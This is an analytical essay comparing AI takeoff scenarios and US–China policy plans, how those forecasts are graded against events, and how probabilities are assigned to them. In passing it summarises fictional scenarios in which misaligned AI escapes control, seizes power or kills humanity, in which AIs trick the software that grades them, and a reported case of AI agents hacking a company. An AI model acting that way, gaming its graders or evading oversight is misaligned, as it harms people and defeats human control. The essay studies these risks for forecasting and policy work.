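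How far a rival lags behind matters most under B and C, which work only if the leader can give up some of its lead. A and S are meant to make the lead irrelevant.

In a discussion of the launch, one author at AI Futures Project said Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". A commenter in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?* makes the main argument against it, that a ban can't last forever. When the ban collapsed, the world would face the same choice again, perhaps with a stronger China.

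The launch discussion also produced a variant of Plan A that severely restricts the supply of chips but lets algorithms improve. Its supporter, who had worked on *AI 2040*, thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. One author agreed that it was competitive with the published version.

### Objections to the deal

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half of an agreement, because it explains how governments would watch and destroy each other's compute but not how they would decide what to allow. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president and Xi Jinping argue, bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

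Treaties are usually meant to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. The critic doubts that the United States and China could agree on any, since a procedure that suited one would tend not to suit the other. If other countries had votes, for instance, they could decide disputes between the two, which neither would want.

AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better proposal. It argued that transparency and the threat to compute would be a big improvement even if governments had to settle each dispute as it came up.

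That may be true once both countries have signed, but the critic's main worry was that they wouldn't sign. Each would be giving its greatest rival a way to wreck its economy in return for protection against a much vaguer danger. China might also depend less on AI chips than America does and decide that it would gain if both sides lost theirs. As with MAIM, neither side would have a clear signal that the other had gone too far.

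*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full draft text of a treaty stricter than Plan A, and a plan to introduce it in stages. The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. Under Plan A, governments have to keep deciding how much further AI may go. They would have fewer such decisions to make under the treaty, because it mostly forbids things.

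Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that there may be no terms that the United States and China would both accept. Plan A attracts Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would probably refuse those concessions. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Checking compliance through inspections would not give either country a reason to keep complying.

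Friedman also objects that Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, with the United States suddenly able to direct private industry as China can and China as open to outside auditors as the United States. The plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, which he says ignores the host countries' own interests. He adds that such exposed data centres could tempt either side to strike first in a crisis.

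The authors accept part of this. By Friedman's account, they individually give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Alexander acknowledges that the story assumes America acts wisely, while its rivals have to behave realistically. Friedman's objection about Washington remains largely unanswered because the authors assumed American consent.

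The AI Futures Project argued that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, it would have less reason to sign, but the United States would have more. This makes a deal more likely only if the leader doesn't lose interest as quickly as the follower gains it. In the race ending, China offers a treaty in November 2027 and the United States turns it down.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should start with an easier step, regulating its own companies, and then invite China to match it. Because Chinese progress depends a lot on copying American work, slowing America would slow China too. The United States wouldn't have to give Chinese companies its algorithms at the outset, which partly answers Friedman's objection. But America would lose some of its lead if China slowed less than it did, and China might decline the invitation.

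A critic also objects to Plan A on privacy grounds. Its monitoring equipment could let governments read almost everything people do with AI, and it bans new advanced open-weight models that people could run themselves. By the critic's count, the plan caps fully private computing at the equivalent of 100,000 chips, compared with 100 billion without privacy. AI Futures Project answered that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C or D, and that Plan A would still work fairly well with much more private computing and no ban on open models.

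### Slower stories

In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario that romeo (2025) wrote in three days, takeoff starts five years later. Until 2028, American companies compete mainly for users. More users bring in money and chips, as well as data on what people do with AI agents, which companies use to train better ones. The first company to get about 100 million users in a field becomes very hard to catch.

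China can't easily copy this, so it concentrates on making its own chips. In late 2026 it triples its subsidies to $120 billion a year. The hardest part is lithography, the use of light to print circuits onto silicon. China starts about 15 years behind ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field, but it moves twice as fast as ASML did. By the end of 2027 it can mass-produce chips like America's 2020 models, and by 2032 it masters the most advanced kind of lithography. After talking to experts, romeo came to think this schedule was too fast and put it at about the 30th percentile.

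In the scenario, by about 2030 China leads by a factor of five in energy, talent and robots, but trails by the same factor in money and compute. Superhuman coders arrive in 2032, and the story then branches by takeoff speed.

In the fast branch, American AIs discover brain-like algorithms that need very little data, and superintelligence follows within months, too soon for China to use its factories. The leading company decides how fast to go. It tries to train its AI to love humans but mostly fails. The AI keeps people on Earth for about a century, like old toys, before getting rid of them.

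In the slow branch, superintelligence is about 18 months away, and progress depends on data from the real world. China gradually takes the lead because it has more robots, more researchers and, eventually, more chips. The two countries sabotage each other for about a year, then fight a war with drones and robots. China wins and builds a superintelligence that serves the Communist Party, which takes 95% of the galaxies and leaves other countries their land.

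romeo stresses that this doesn't mean China is better at alignment. The outcomes differ because a fast takeoff favours the country that is already ahead, while a slower one gives industrial strength time to matter. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the branches follow from a decision by a committee. Someone who assigns probabilities to romeo's branches is mostly estimating takeoff speed.

In the Plateau scenario by Özcan and colleagues, takeoff never happens, partly because AIs learn to trick the software that grades them. By early 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, stakes everything on a training run with five times more compute than any public model has used.

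In *A Bright Winter* the run disappoints, investors panic, and AI becomes an ordinary and useful technology. In *Decentralised Mayhem* the run succeeds, and four months later OmniAI, an American competitor, releases the weights of a similar model. By December people have removed its safeguards, and hackers then use it against businesses and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China respond with matching laws against publishing the weights of large models.

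The three governments agree on those laws even though Washington and Beijing are still in a trade war. Neither of the two expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage, so they give up little by agreeing. Under Plan A, they would have to give up much more, at a time when both expect AI to determine who dominates the world.

### If only companies competed

The scenarios differ on nearly every point that earlier sections asked a forecaster to estimate:

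| Scenario | Takeoff starts | Length | China's lag | What states do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | March 2027 | About 10 months | 2 months, then 3 | America refuses a pause; both build robot armies | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | March 2027 | About 13 months | 2 months, then none, then a little | America merges its AI projects and sabotages China's; later a treaty | A small American committee controls superintelligence |
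| *AI 2040*, Plan A | 2030 without the deal | About 10 years with it | Well behind in 2029, then close | They inspect each other's chips and slow down together | Humans keep control; superintelligence in 2040 |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast | 2032 | A few months | China stays behind | The US government leaves the pace to a company | AI escapes human control |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow | 2032 | About 18 months | China takes the lead | Sabotage, then war | China controls superintelligence |
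| Plateau, *A Bright Winter* | Never | – | Not decisive | The arms race fades | AI becomes an ordinary tool |
| Plateau, *Decentralised Mayhem* | Never | – | Not decisive | They restrict open models | Widespread cybercrime |

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors release models in July 2027 that are nearly as good as the one it had in January, so they are about six months behind. If China and every other foreign rival dropped out, OpenBrain could take the three-month delay in the slowdown ending and still be ahead.

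Closer competitors would leave OpenBrain less time to pause than China's DeepCent does. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. A company that stopped alone would soon lose its lead, but Washington could order all three to stop, which it can't do with DeepCent. In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, and the president sides with OpenBrain, which he would have less reason to do without a foreign rival.

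Without rivalry between the United States and China, the war in romeo's slow branch would disappear, along with China's victory and the bargains between American and Chinese AIs. Plan A would need American laws instead of a treaty, although companies would still lobby against them. The takeover in the race ending could still happen, but Agent-5 would need another way to persuade people to give it weapons and robot factories.

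If China weren't competing, a small group could still end up with enormous power. In the slowdown ending, the president merges the American projects to stay ahead of China. There would be less reason to do that without the rivalry, but one company might win the commercial race outright. In *Silicon Blackmail*, one of the endings by Özcan and colleagues, a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. *Decentralised Mayhem* would also remain possible, since it begins when one American company releases its answer to another's breakthrough.

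Without China, the fast branch of romeo's story would hardly change. One company chooses the pace, the government knows little about what is happening, and the attempt to make the AI love humans fails for technical reasons. The company might work longer on alignment, but only if its American competitors or the government let it.

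## Checking a scenario against events

Most of the branches in these scenarios lie in 2027 or later, but *AI 2027* describes 2025 and 2026 in detail, so people can already compare its early chapters with what happened. The AI Futures Project uses such comparisons to forecast. The forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are following roughly the same course. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and shifts the remaining dates to match. Shifting the dates won't help if events take an entirely different course.

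### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, score each numerical prediction with a pace multiplier:

pace multiplier = progress made ÷ progress predicted for the same period

A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, the best score at the start of the scenario was 72%, and the prediction for mid-2025 was 85%. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the multiplier is 2.5 ÷ 13, or about 0.19.

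A multiplier calculated over such a short period is sensitive to small changes. Two more percentage points would have raised it to 0.35. But the forecast was still too high, since the best score at the end of the year was only 81%.

Some predictions are easier to score by how long they take to come true. In the scenario, leading AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months to reach that valuation, a third of the predicted pace. But its annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

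A forecaster can turn a pace multiplier into a date by dividing the scenario's elapsed time by the multiplier. The takeoff in *AI 2027* runs from about 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At a pace of 0.65, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after that date, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation assumes a constant pace, which is doubtful because the scenario describes accelerating progress.

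### From 65% to five months ahead

The first outside check was generous. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress only about a month behind the scenario. That sounds like a near-perfect score, but a one-month delay on a four-month prediction is a pace of 80%. The authors' own grades began lower, then rose:

| Date | Grade | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Numerical predictions for 2025 |
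| July 2026 | About 75% | The same approach with more data (preliminary) |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | A revised set, without some of the oldest predictions |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead | Only how much AI is speeding up AI progress |

Some of the differences come from the choice of method. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the scores within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. A plain average of the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The plain average is higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because they were less sure what AI could do with a given amount of compute than how much compute there would be. Their reason is good, but a different average would have raised February's grade as much as five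 months of new data did.

The prediction itself can also be unclear. METR's time horizons (at 80% success) grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

The November grade comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up the company's progress by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. The August grade could still be below schedule, because average progress over the whole period can be slow even when current progress is fast. Suppose a scenario has AI advancing one unit a month for 18 months, but AI actually advances 0.6 units a month for the first year and 1.2 units a month for the next six months. It has then covered 14.4 of the 18 units, or 80%, but is advancing 20%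 faster than in the scenario.

This removes only part of the conflict. In August, AI Futures Project also graded how much AI was speeding up research, and that score was far below most of the others. AI's contribution would have had to grow extraordinarily fast to go from well behind schedule to five months ahead in three months. It is more likely that at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

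The August score was low partly because AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of AI's contribution at the start of the scenario. It explained that it wrote *AI 2027* before METR's first trial of AI coding tools, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. For example, if it had assumed a rise from 1.2 to 1.4 and the true rise was from 1 to 1.2, the gain would be as large as predicted but would count as no progress when measured from the original starting point of 1.2.

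The five-month lead is also uncertain. In *AI 2027*, algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so a 1.7-fold acceleration overall requires algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast as normal. OpenBrain passes that speed around January 2027, when Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. By this rough conversion, Anthropic was two or three months ahead rather than five. If the true acceleration was 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, algorithmic progress was about 1.5 times as fast as normal. OpenBrain reaches that speed in early 2026, so Anthropic would be more than half a year behind.

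### Right about coding, wrong about Beijing

AI Futures Project judged the scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). As in the scenario, personal assistants struggled to find users while coding agents thrived. OpenAI's shopping tool, for instance, had disappointing results in a trial with Walmart. But the chapter also describes AI speeding up algorithmic progress by 50%, which is much harder to confirm than the share of code AI writes.

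Some security predictions came true early. By April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside project, had marked 27 of the 53 scenario predictions it follows as confirmed, ahead or on track. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario gives Agent-2 comparable abilities. Dealings between the US Defense Department and AI companies were also ahead of schedule, but growth in compute and benchmark scores was mostly behind. The scenario's account of the US government has held up better than its account of China's.

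*AI 2027* predicted that OpenBrain's American competitors would trail it by three to nine months, but the actual gap between the leading companies in early 2026 was zero to two months. This affects the scenario's later branches because a company with a rival a few weeks behind has less time to pause, whatever China does.

The scenario's clearest miss is its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", in which China starts to nationalise AI research. DeepCent's collective soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to its new site. In August, AI Futures Project wrote that it had no expertise on China but would probably have heard if this had happened.

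The chapter's numbers were more accurate than its plot. It puts China about six months behind, and AI Futures Project has since revised its August estimate of the real lag from four months to about seven. In the scenario, China also relies partly on smuggled chips. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a late-November Bloomberg report that Nvidia chips not approved for export to China were running in at least two Chinese data centres.

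There is still no public sign of a merger. In June, *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) described competition among Chinese AI companies as brutal, and in September, *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) called Beijing's approach "managed pluralism". *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* (Osawa) reports that three big companies from other parts of the tech industry, which it compares to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, have also started building their own language models. The government is funding some of this variety. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang) describes national funds that have committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures, many of them young companies.

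Beijing has taken AI more seriously in other ways. Semafor's *China doubles down on pledge for AI self-reliance* (2026) reports that it blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus and renewed its promises of self-reliance. It is also centralising some of the resources that the scenario's collective shares. A new state-owned company will pool national data, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*, and a national network is meant to pool computing power across public and private data centres. But the companies still compete, whereas in the scenario their best researchers eventually join a single group.

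The nationalisation that *AI 2027* predicts in China may be late, or it may never happen. The scenario places it in mid-2026, about 15 months after the start. At 75% of the predicted pace, those 15 months become 20, which moves it to December 2026. At 65%, it moves to March 2027. Slower progress would be a fair explanation for the delay if political decisions kept pace with AI progress, but Beijing may never decide to nationalise. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), published less than three months after *AI 2027*, found that Chinese leaders mostly discussed AI as a way to improve industry and the economy. A government with those aims has good reason to keep many companies competing.

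The miss affects the rest of the story. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain partly because China concentrates its AI chips at DeepCent, almost half of them at first and nearly all by August 2027. By the formula in the section on measuring the gap, if four companies shared the country's chips equally, each would be about seven months further behind on compute alone than a single project with all the chips. The companies could make up some of that time by copying American models, but a writer revising the scenario would have to explain how.

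### The record of *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay offers a longer record, and somebody outside his organisation has graded part of it. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) breaks the chapters on 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

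More than half of the predictions were right, which is impressive for an essay written before ChatGPT, though those about later years were less accurate. The grader thought Kokotajlo predicted specific technical developments better than effects on society. For instance, he was nearly right about how much computing power the largest training run would use in 2024, but wrongly expected enthusiasm for chatbots to fade that year. He also expected many new factories to end the chip shortage, but only about three of the factories that opened between 2022 and 2024 could make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

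These grades are fairly rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mainly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Lifland did not check every grade or endorse them all.

The other favourable reviews come from people with a closer connection to the essay. Scott Alexander, who was by then helping to write the sequel, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions such as the date of the chip controls. Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself with Collier, who called its accuracy frightening. Kokotajlo claimed credit for foreseeing AI agents and models that write notes to themselves before they answer. He conceded that he had wrongly expected companies to train agents on games such as Diplomacy and Americans to split into separate internets by ideology.

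Collier asked how much this record should make her trust *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite". The newer scenario covers fewer years, but he thinks it has to be right about more technological transitions, including AI systems that learn continuously and the takeoff itself, which nobody has a record of predicting.

### What the grades can't show

*AI 2027* was graded by its own authors, who chose which sentences to turn into numbers, estimated several of the actual values and decided how to average the scores. They have been fairly hard on themselves, and their February grade was lower than the one from an outside check in autumn 2025. But an author who wants to be fair can still interpret an ambiguous sentence to match what happened.

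Fifteen predictions also provide less evidence than they seem to, because many depend on the same things. If investors put more money into AI, for example, valuations, spending and compute all rise. If the errors in the 15 predictions have an average correlation of 0.5, their average is about as informative as the average of two independent predictions (15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9).

Dropping old predictions can change the grade by itself. In August, AI Futures Project removed its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its compute predictions for late 2025. There is a case for this, since old results are weak evidence of the current pace. But suppose five scores average 65%, and one of them is the 19% for SWE-bench. Removing that score raises the average to about 77%. Forecasters should publish one score for recent progress and another covering all the predictions they have made.

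Other measures may not belong in the average. The authors' biggest error in August was about public awareness of AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen. This counts against the scenario, but it shouldn't lead anyone to forecast a later takeoff, because AI doesn't improve more slowly when fewer people are thinking about it.

An accurate forecast is more informative if other forecasters did worse. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents, like *AI 2027*, overestimated SWE-bench scores, predicting 88% by the end of the year. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* therefore looks unusually accurate on revenue and ordinary on benchmarks. Benchmarks may not distinguish between the rival views, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late and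 still expect rapid gains on tests, because they think the tests measure the wrong things.

There is much less to check on the behavior of states. *AI 2027* makes dozens of checkable technical predictions but predicts only one big decision by Beijing, and it gives no probability for that decision. The prediction's failure is unremarkable if the probability was 40%, but a probability of 90% would have been seriously overconfident.

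*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has a similar weak point. *Situational Awareness A Two Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade, and the scorecard argues that this error undermines the essay's account of geopolitics. Two scenarios are too few to prove that AI forecasters are generally worse at predicting governments. But the scenarios' successful technical predictions came largely from extending trends in compute, spending and test scores, and no such trend exists for predicting whether Xi Jinping will nationalise an industry or accept a treaty.

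## Giving each scenario a weight

Political decisions rarely follow a trend, so any probability for them rests largely on judgement. Some scenario planners therefore prefer not to give one. Even without stated probabilities, a government that spends ten times as much preparing for one future as for another is treating the first as more likely or more important. Other people can check that choice more easily if someone writes the weights down.

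### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Wack's planners at Shell did not assign probabilities to their scenarios. They worried that managers would otherwise prepare only for the scenario rated most likely, which would defeat the purpose of writing several.

Climate researchers had a similar dispute. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the next year that policymakers can't judge the risk of dangerous warming without probabilities. If experts didn't supply them, he argued, users would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so nobody can assign them probabilities the way scientists can for physical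 processes.

The way people used RCP8.5, a later climate scenario, supports Schneider. Its very high emissions would require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. Many researchers and journalists still called it "business as usual", as Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* in 2020. Publishing the scenario with a low probability might have prevented some of this.

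The point about human choices applies even more to AI, since a few leaders could decide whether anyone slows down. A forecaster can still give probabilities, as long as readers understand that they describe the forecaster's uncertainty and not a measured frequency. But leaders should not assign probabilities to their own decisions. An American president needs to know how likely China is to slow down if the United States does, and how likely if it doesn't. The probability that the United States will slow down is useful to everyone except the president, who makes that decision.

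In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, proposed a way to combine scenarios with probabilities. Planners write several very different scenarios. For each one, they list events that would show fairly soon whether the world was heading that way, and ask forecasters how likely those events are. For a scenario with an AI treaty, they might ask how likely American and Chinese officials are to agree by the end of 2027 on a way to count each other's chips.

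This seems the best of the three approaches for AI takeoff. The scenarios help forecasters consider unlikely futures, and forecasters can score their answers to the short-term questions. But a question may be easy to settle without being very informative. For example, two governments might agree on how to count chips and then never limit what anyone does with them.

### The no-slowdown condition

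A probability is hard to use if readers don't know the assumptions behind it. Before August 2026, AI Futures Project's documents implied that its dates allowed for the chance that governments would slow AI down. But its forecasters had hardly thought about this, and some had explicitly assumed no slowdown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made the dates conditional on no slowdown, because the forecasters considered this more informative than allowing for every possible slowdown. Readers can't safely compare the new dates with the old ones, because it isn't clear how much delay the old ones included.

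The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, on the condition that nobody slows AI down. If there is an 80% chance that nobody does, the overall chance falls to 28–52%, plus a little for futures in which a slowdown comes too late or is too weak to prevent TED-AI before then.

Scenarios that include a slowdown deserve some weight. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. But companies that support a slowdown may not have slowed down themselves. METR studied Anthropic until almost seven weeks after Amodei published an essay making his case on 12 September, and still found the company improving its models at about twice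 the old pace.

Multiplying the chance that a fast takeoff is feasible by the overall chance of no slowdown can also give the wrong answer, because a slowdown is probably more likely when AI is about to take off quickly. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 50% chance of being technically feasible, and governments would slow AI down in half of the futures where it is feasible but in only 10% of the others. The overall chance of no slowdown is then 70%, and multiplying gives a 35% chance of a fast takeoff. The correct figure is 25%, because governments would slow AI down in half of the futures where a fast takeoff is feasible.

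Other forecasters handle slowdowns differently. ronbodkin leaves them out of the basic model, then separately considers what would happen if researchers had to understand and answer for the AI's work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* already includes regulation in its forecast, where it accounts for much of the chance that AGI will take more than three years to spread through the economy. Multiplying that forecast by the chance of no regulation would therefore count the same delay twice.

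### A table with invented numbers

A forecaster can consider state behavior and takeoff speed together by first asking what states will do, then how likely a fast takeoff is in each case. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. A fast takeoff here means superintelligence within a year of an AC.

| What states do | Probability | Chance of fast takeoff if they do it | Both happen | They do it, but takeoff is slower or never comes |
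|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 55% | 50% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Agreed slowdown | 20% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Disruption by conflict or supply shock | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| One-sided lead | 15% | 40% | 6% | 9% |
| Total | 100% | – | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third. For an open race, 55% × 50% = 27.5%, which is the weight of the scenario "fast takeoff in an open race". The fourth column adds up to 37.5%, the overall chance of a fast takeoff.

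In an open race, where both governments let their companies go as fast as they can, the chance of a fast takeoff is only 50%, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them. Under an agreed slowdown, the chance is 10%, because the deal could collapse or a secret project could succeed. A war or blockade could cut off the supply of chips, but a country might already have enough of them. With a one-sided lead, the leading country can go fast but has less reason to.

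On these numbers, if takeoff is fast, there is a 73% chance that it happens in an open race (27.5 ÷ 37.5). The chance that an open race leads to a fast takeoff is lower, at 50%, with a slower takeoff or none making up the other 50%.

The table only works if every future belongs in exactly one row. The world could race until 2029 and then sign a treaty, as in *AI 2040*, so the forecaster needs a rule, such as classifying each future by what states are doing when an AC arrives. The forecaster also needs to decide whether sabotage counts as disruption. If it does, anyone who accepts Delaney's 42% chance of a Chinese attack on American AI development has to raise that row above 10%.

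An AI Futures Project probability that is conditional on nobody slowing AI down belongs in the third column, mainly in the row for an open race. Using it as the total would ignore the other rows. Lifland's 30% chance of a takeoff within a year is harder to place, because he gave it in December 2025, before the organisation had settled on the assumptions behind its forecasts.

Some guesses affect the total much more than others. Raising the chance of a fast takeoff in an open race from 50% to 60% adds 5.5 percentage points to the total. The same change in the row for disruption adds only one point, so it makes sense to spend more time on the first estimate.

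### Published odds of a race or a deal

The most detailed published odds cover the plans in *AI 2040*. Five of its authors estimated how likely each plan is to happen, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises their estimates. The estimates split Plan C into C+, a slowdown through American regulation, and C, a slowdown that the leading company undertakes alone. The last two columns are Lifland's medians, assuming that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. A takeover here means that misaligned AIs seize power.

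| Plan | Chance that it happens | Time from AC to an AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a verified deal to slow down | 3–15% | About 6 years | 72% |
| B: sabotage China, then use the lead for safety | 8–15% | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| C: the leading company gives up some of its lead | 10–20% | About 1.1 years | 40% |
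| D: race | 25–50% | About 1 year | 25% |

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely, but Thomas Larsen, who led the project, gives it 50% and Lifland only 25%. Plan S, the indefinite halt, doesn't have its own estimate and falls under "other".

Rodriguez and Cox report higher odds for Plan A, 5–20%, perhaps because their figure covers Plan A "or something like it". To estimate the chance of any agreed slowdown, a forecaster should start from this broader figure and add the chance of an international halt, unless that figure already includes it.

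Kokotajlo's own odds changed within weeks of publication. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On a Lawfare podcast in August, the host said Kokotajlo had since raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D from 30% to 20%, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute this. He was encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

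These odds are the considered guesses of a few people who know each other and want a particular outcome, so they are weak evidence about what governments will do. They may also be out of date. The deal in *AI 2040* comes in 2029, but several of its authors now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody slows down. If they are right, a deal would have to happen about two years earlier than in the scenario, or after AI had taken over AI research.

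### Errors in assigning weights

People tend to give too much weight to the scenario they can picture best, partly because of the conjunction fallacy. *AI 2027* is the most vivid account of a fast takeoff in an open race, but the 27.5% in the invented table covers every way that could happen. Its specific story, with a theft in February and a committee vote in October, should get only a tiny share of that figure. A slower takeoff in an open race has the same weight in the table but would be easy to neglect because fewer people have read a story about it.

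The weights also have to add up to 100%. The published ranges for the *AI 2040* plans can't be used directly as weights, because the lowest figures add up to 54% and the highest to 125%. Each range combines the views of five people, so a reader should use one person's complete set of estimates or average each plan across all five.

When a forecaster's weights add up to more than 100%, the usual remedy is to shrink them all in proportion. This is reasonable if the forecaster was too confident about everything. But if the categories overlap, for example because a war could break out during an open race, shrinking the weights doesn't fix the overlap, and the forecaster should redefine the categories instead. If the weights add up to less than 100%, something is missing, and it is better to add a row for "none of these" than to inflate the others.

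Another error is to estimate the probabilities of takeoff speed and state behaviour separately and multiply them as if the two were independent. In the invented table, an agreed slowdown has a 20% chance and a fast takeoff has a 37.5% chance. Multiplying these gives a 7.5% chance of both together, nearly four times the correct figure of 2%. The same method gives about 21% for a fast takeoff and an open race together, instead of 27.5%.

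Lifland estimates that takeoff would last about six times as long under Plan A as under Plan D, which shows how strong the connection might be. An earlier version of the plans, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), has the same pattern. It gives ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government acts alone, and two to nine months if only the leading company is willing to act. Takeoff speed can also affect cooperation, since a very fast takeoff might be over before governments could negotiate anything.

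### Probability and planning effort

A scenario's probability doesn't settle how much effort it deserves. That also depends on how bad the outcome could be and how much anyone can do about it:

value of effort = probability of the scenario × harm at stake × reduction in the chance of that harm

Suppose a government can fund one of two projects. The first prepares for a slower takeoff in an open race, which the government thinks is 40% likely. The main danger there is a series of serious accidents from which the country would recover, with a harm of 10 on some scale. The project would reduce the chance of these accidents by 5 percentage points. The second prepares for a future in which Washington and Beijing both want to stop a fast takeoff but can't check each other's data centres. The government thinks this is 10% likely. Failure would be a catastrophe with a harm of 100, and having inspection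 equipment ready would reduce the chance of failure by 10 percentage points.

| Scenario | Probability | Harm at stake | Reduction in its chance | Value of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower takeoff, open race | 40% | 10 | 5 points | 0.2 |
| Both sides want a deal but can't verify it | 10% | 100 | 10 points | 1 |

These numbers are also invented. The money should go to the second project, which addresses the 10% scenario, because it does five times as much good. If the harm were 100 in both cases, the first project would do twice as much good as the second, so the choice depends heavily on how bad the accidents could be.

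The AI Futures Project compares its work to the US military's detailed war games about Taiwan. Such games can be worthwhile even if war is unlikely, because losing a war would be so damaging and preparing for one takes years.

The same reasoning explains why people spent a year on Plan A while giving it odds of 15% or less. AI Futures Project called it "plausible enough to aim for". Greenblatt wrote that it isn't likely to happen but seems worth pushing for, according to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. Another reader, Marius Hobbhahn, at first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that the need for so much luck showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was the best available.

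Lifland's estimates make it possible to check whether the effort is worthwhile. Suppose a campaign moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A. The chance of avoiding a takeover is 47 points higher under Plan A than under Plan D, so the overall chance rises by 0.47 points. If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening, safety work that helps only under Plan D would have to improve the odds there by about 1.2 points to do as much good. It is unclear which would be easier, and supporters of Plan A need to answer that question.

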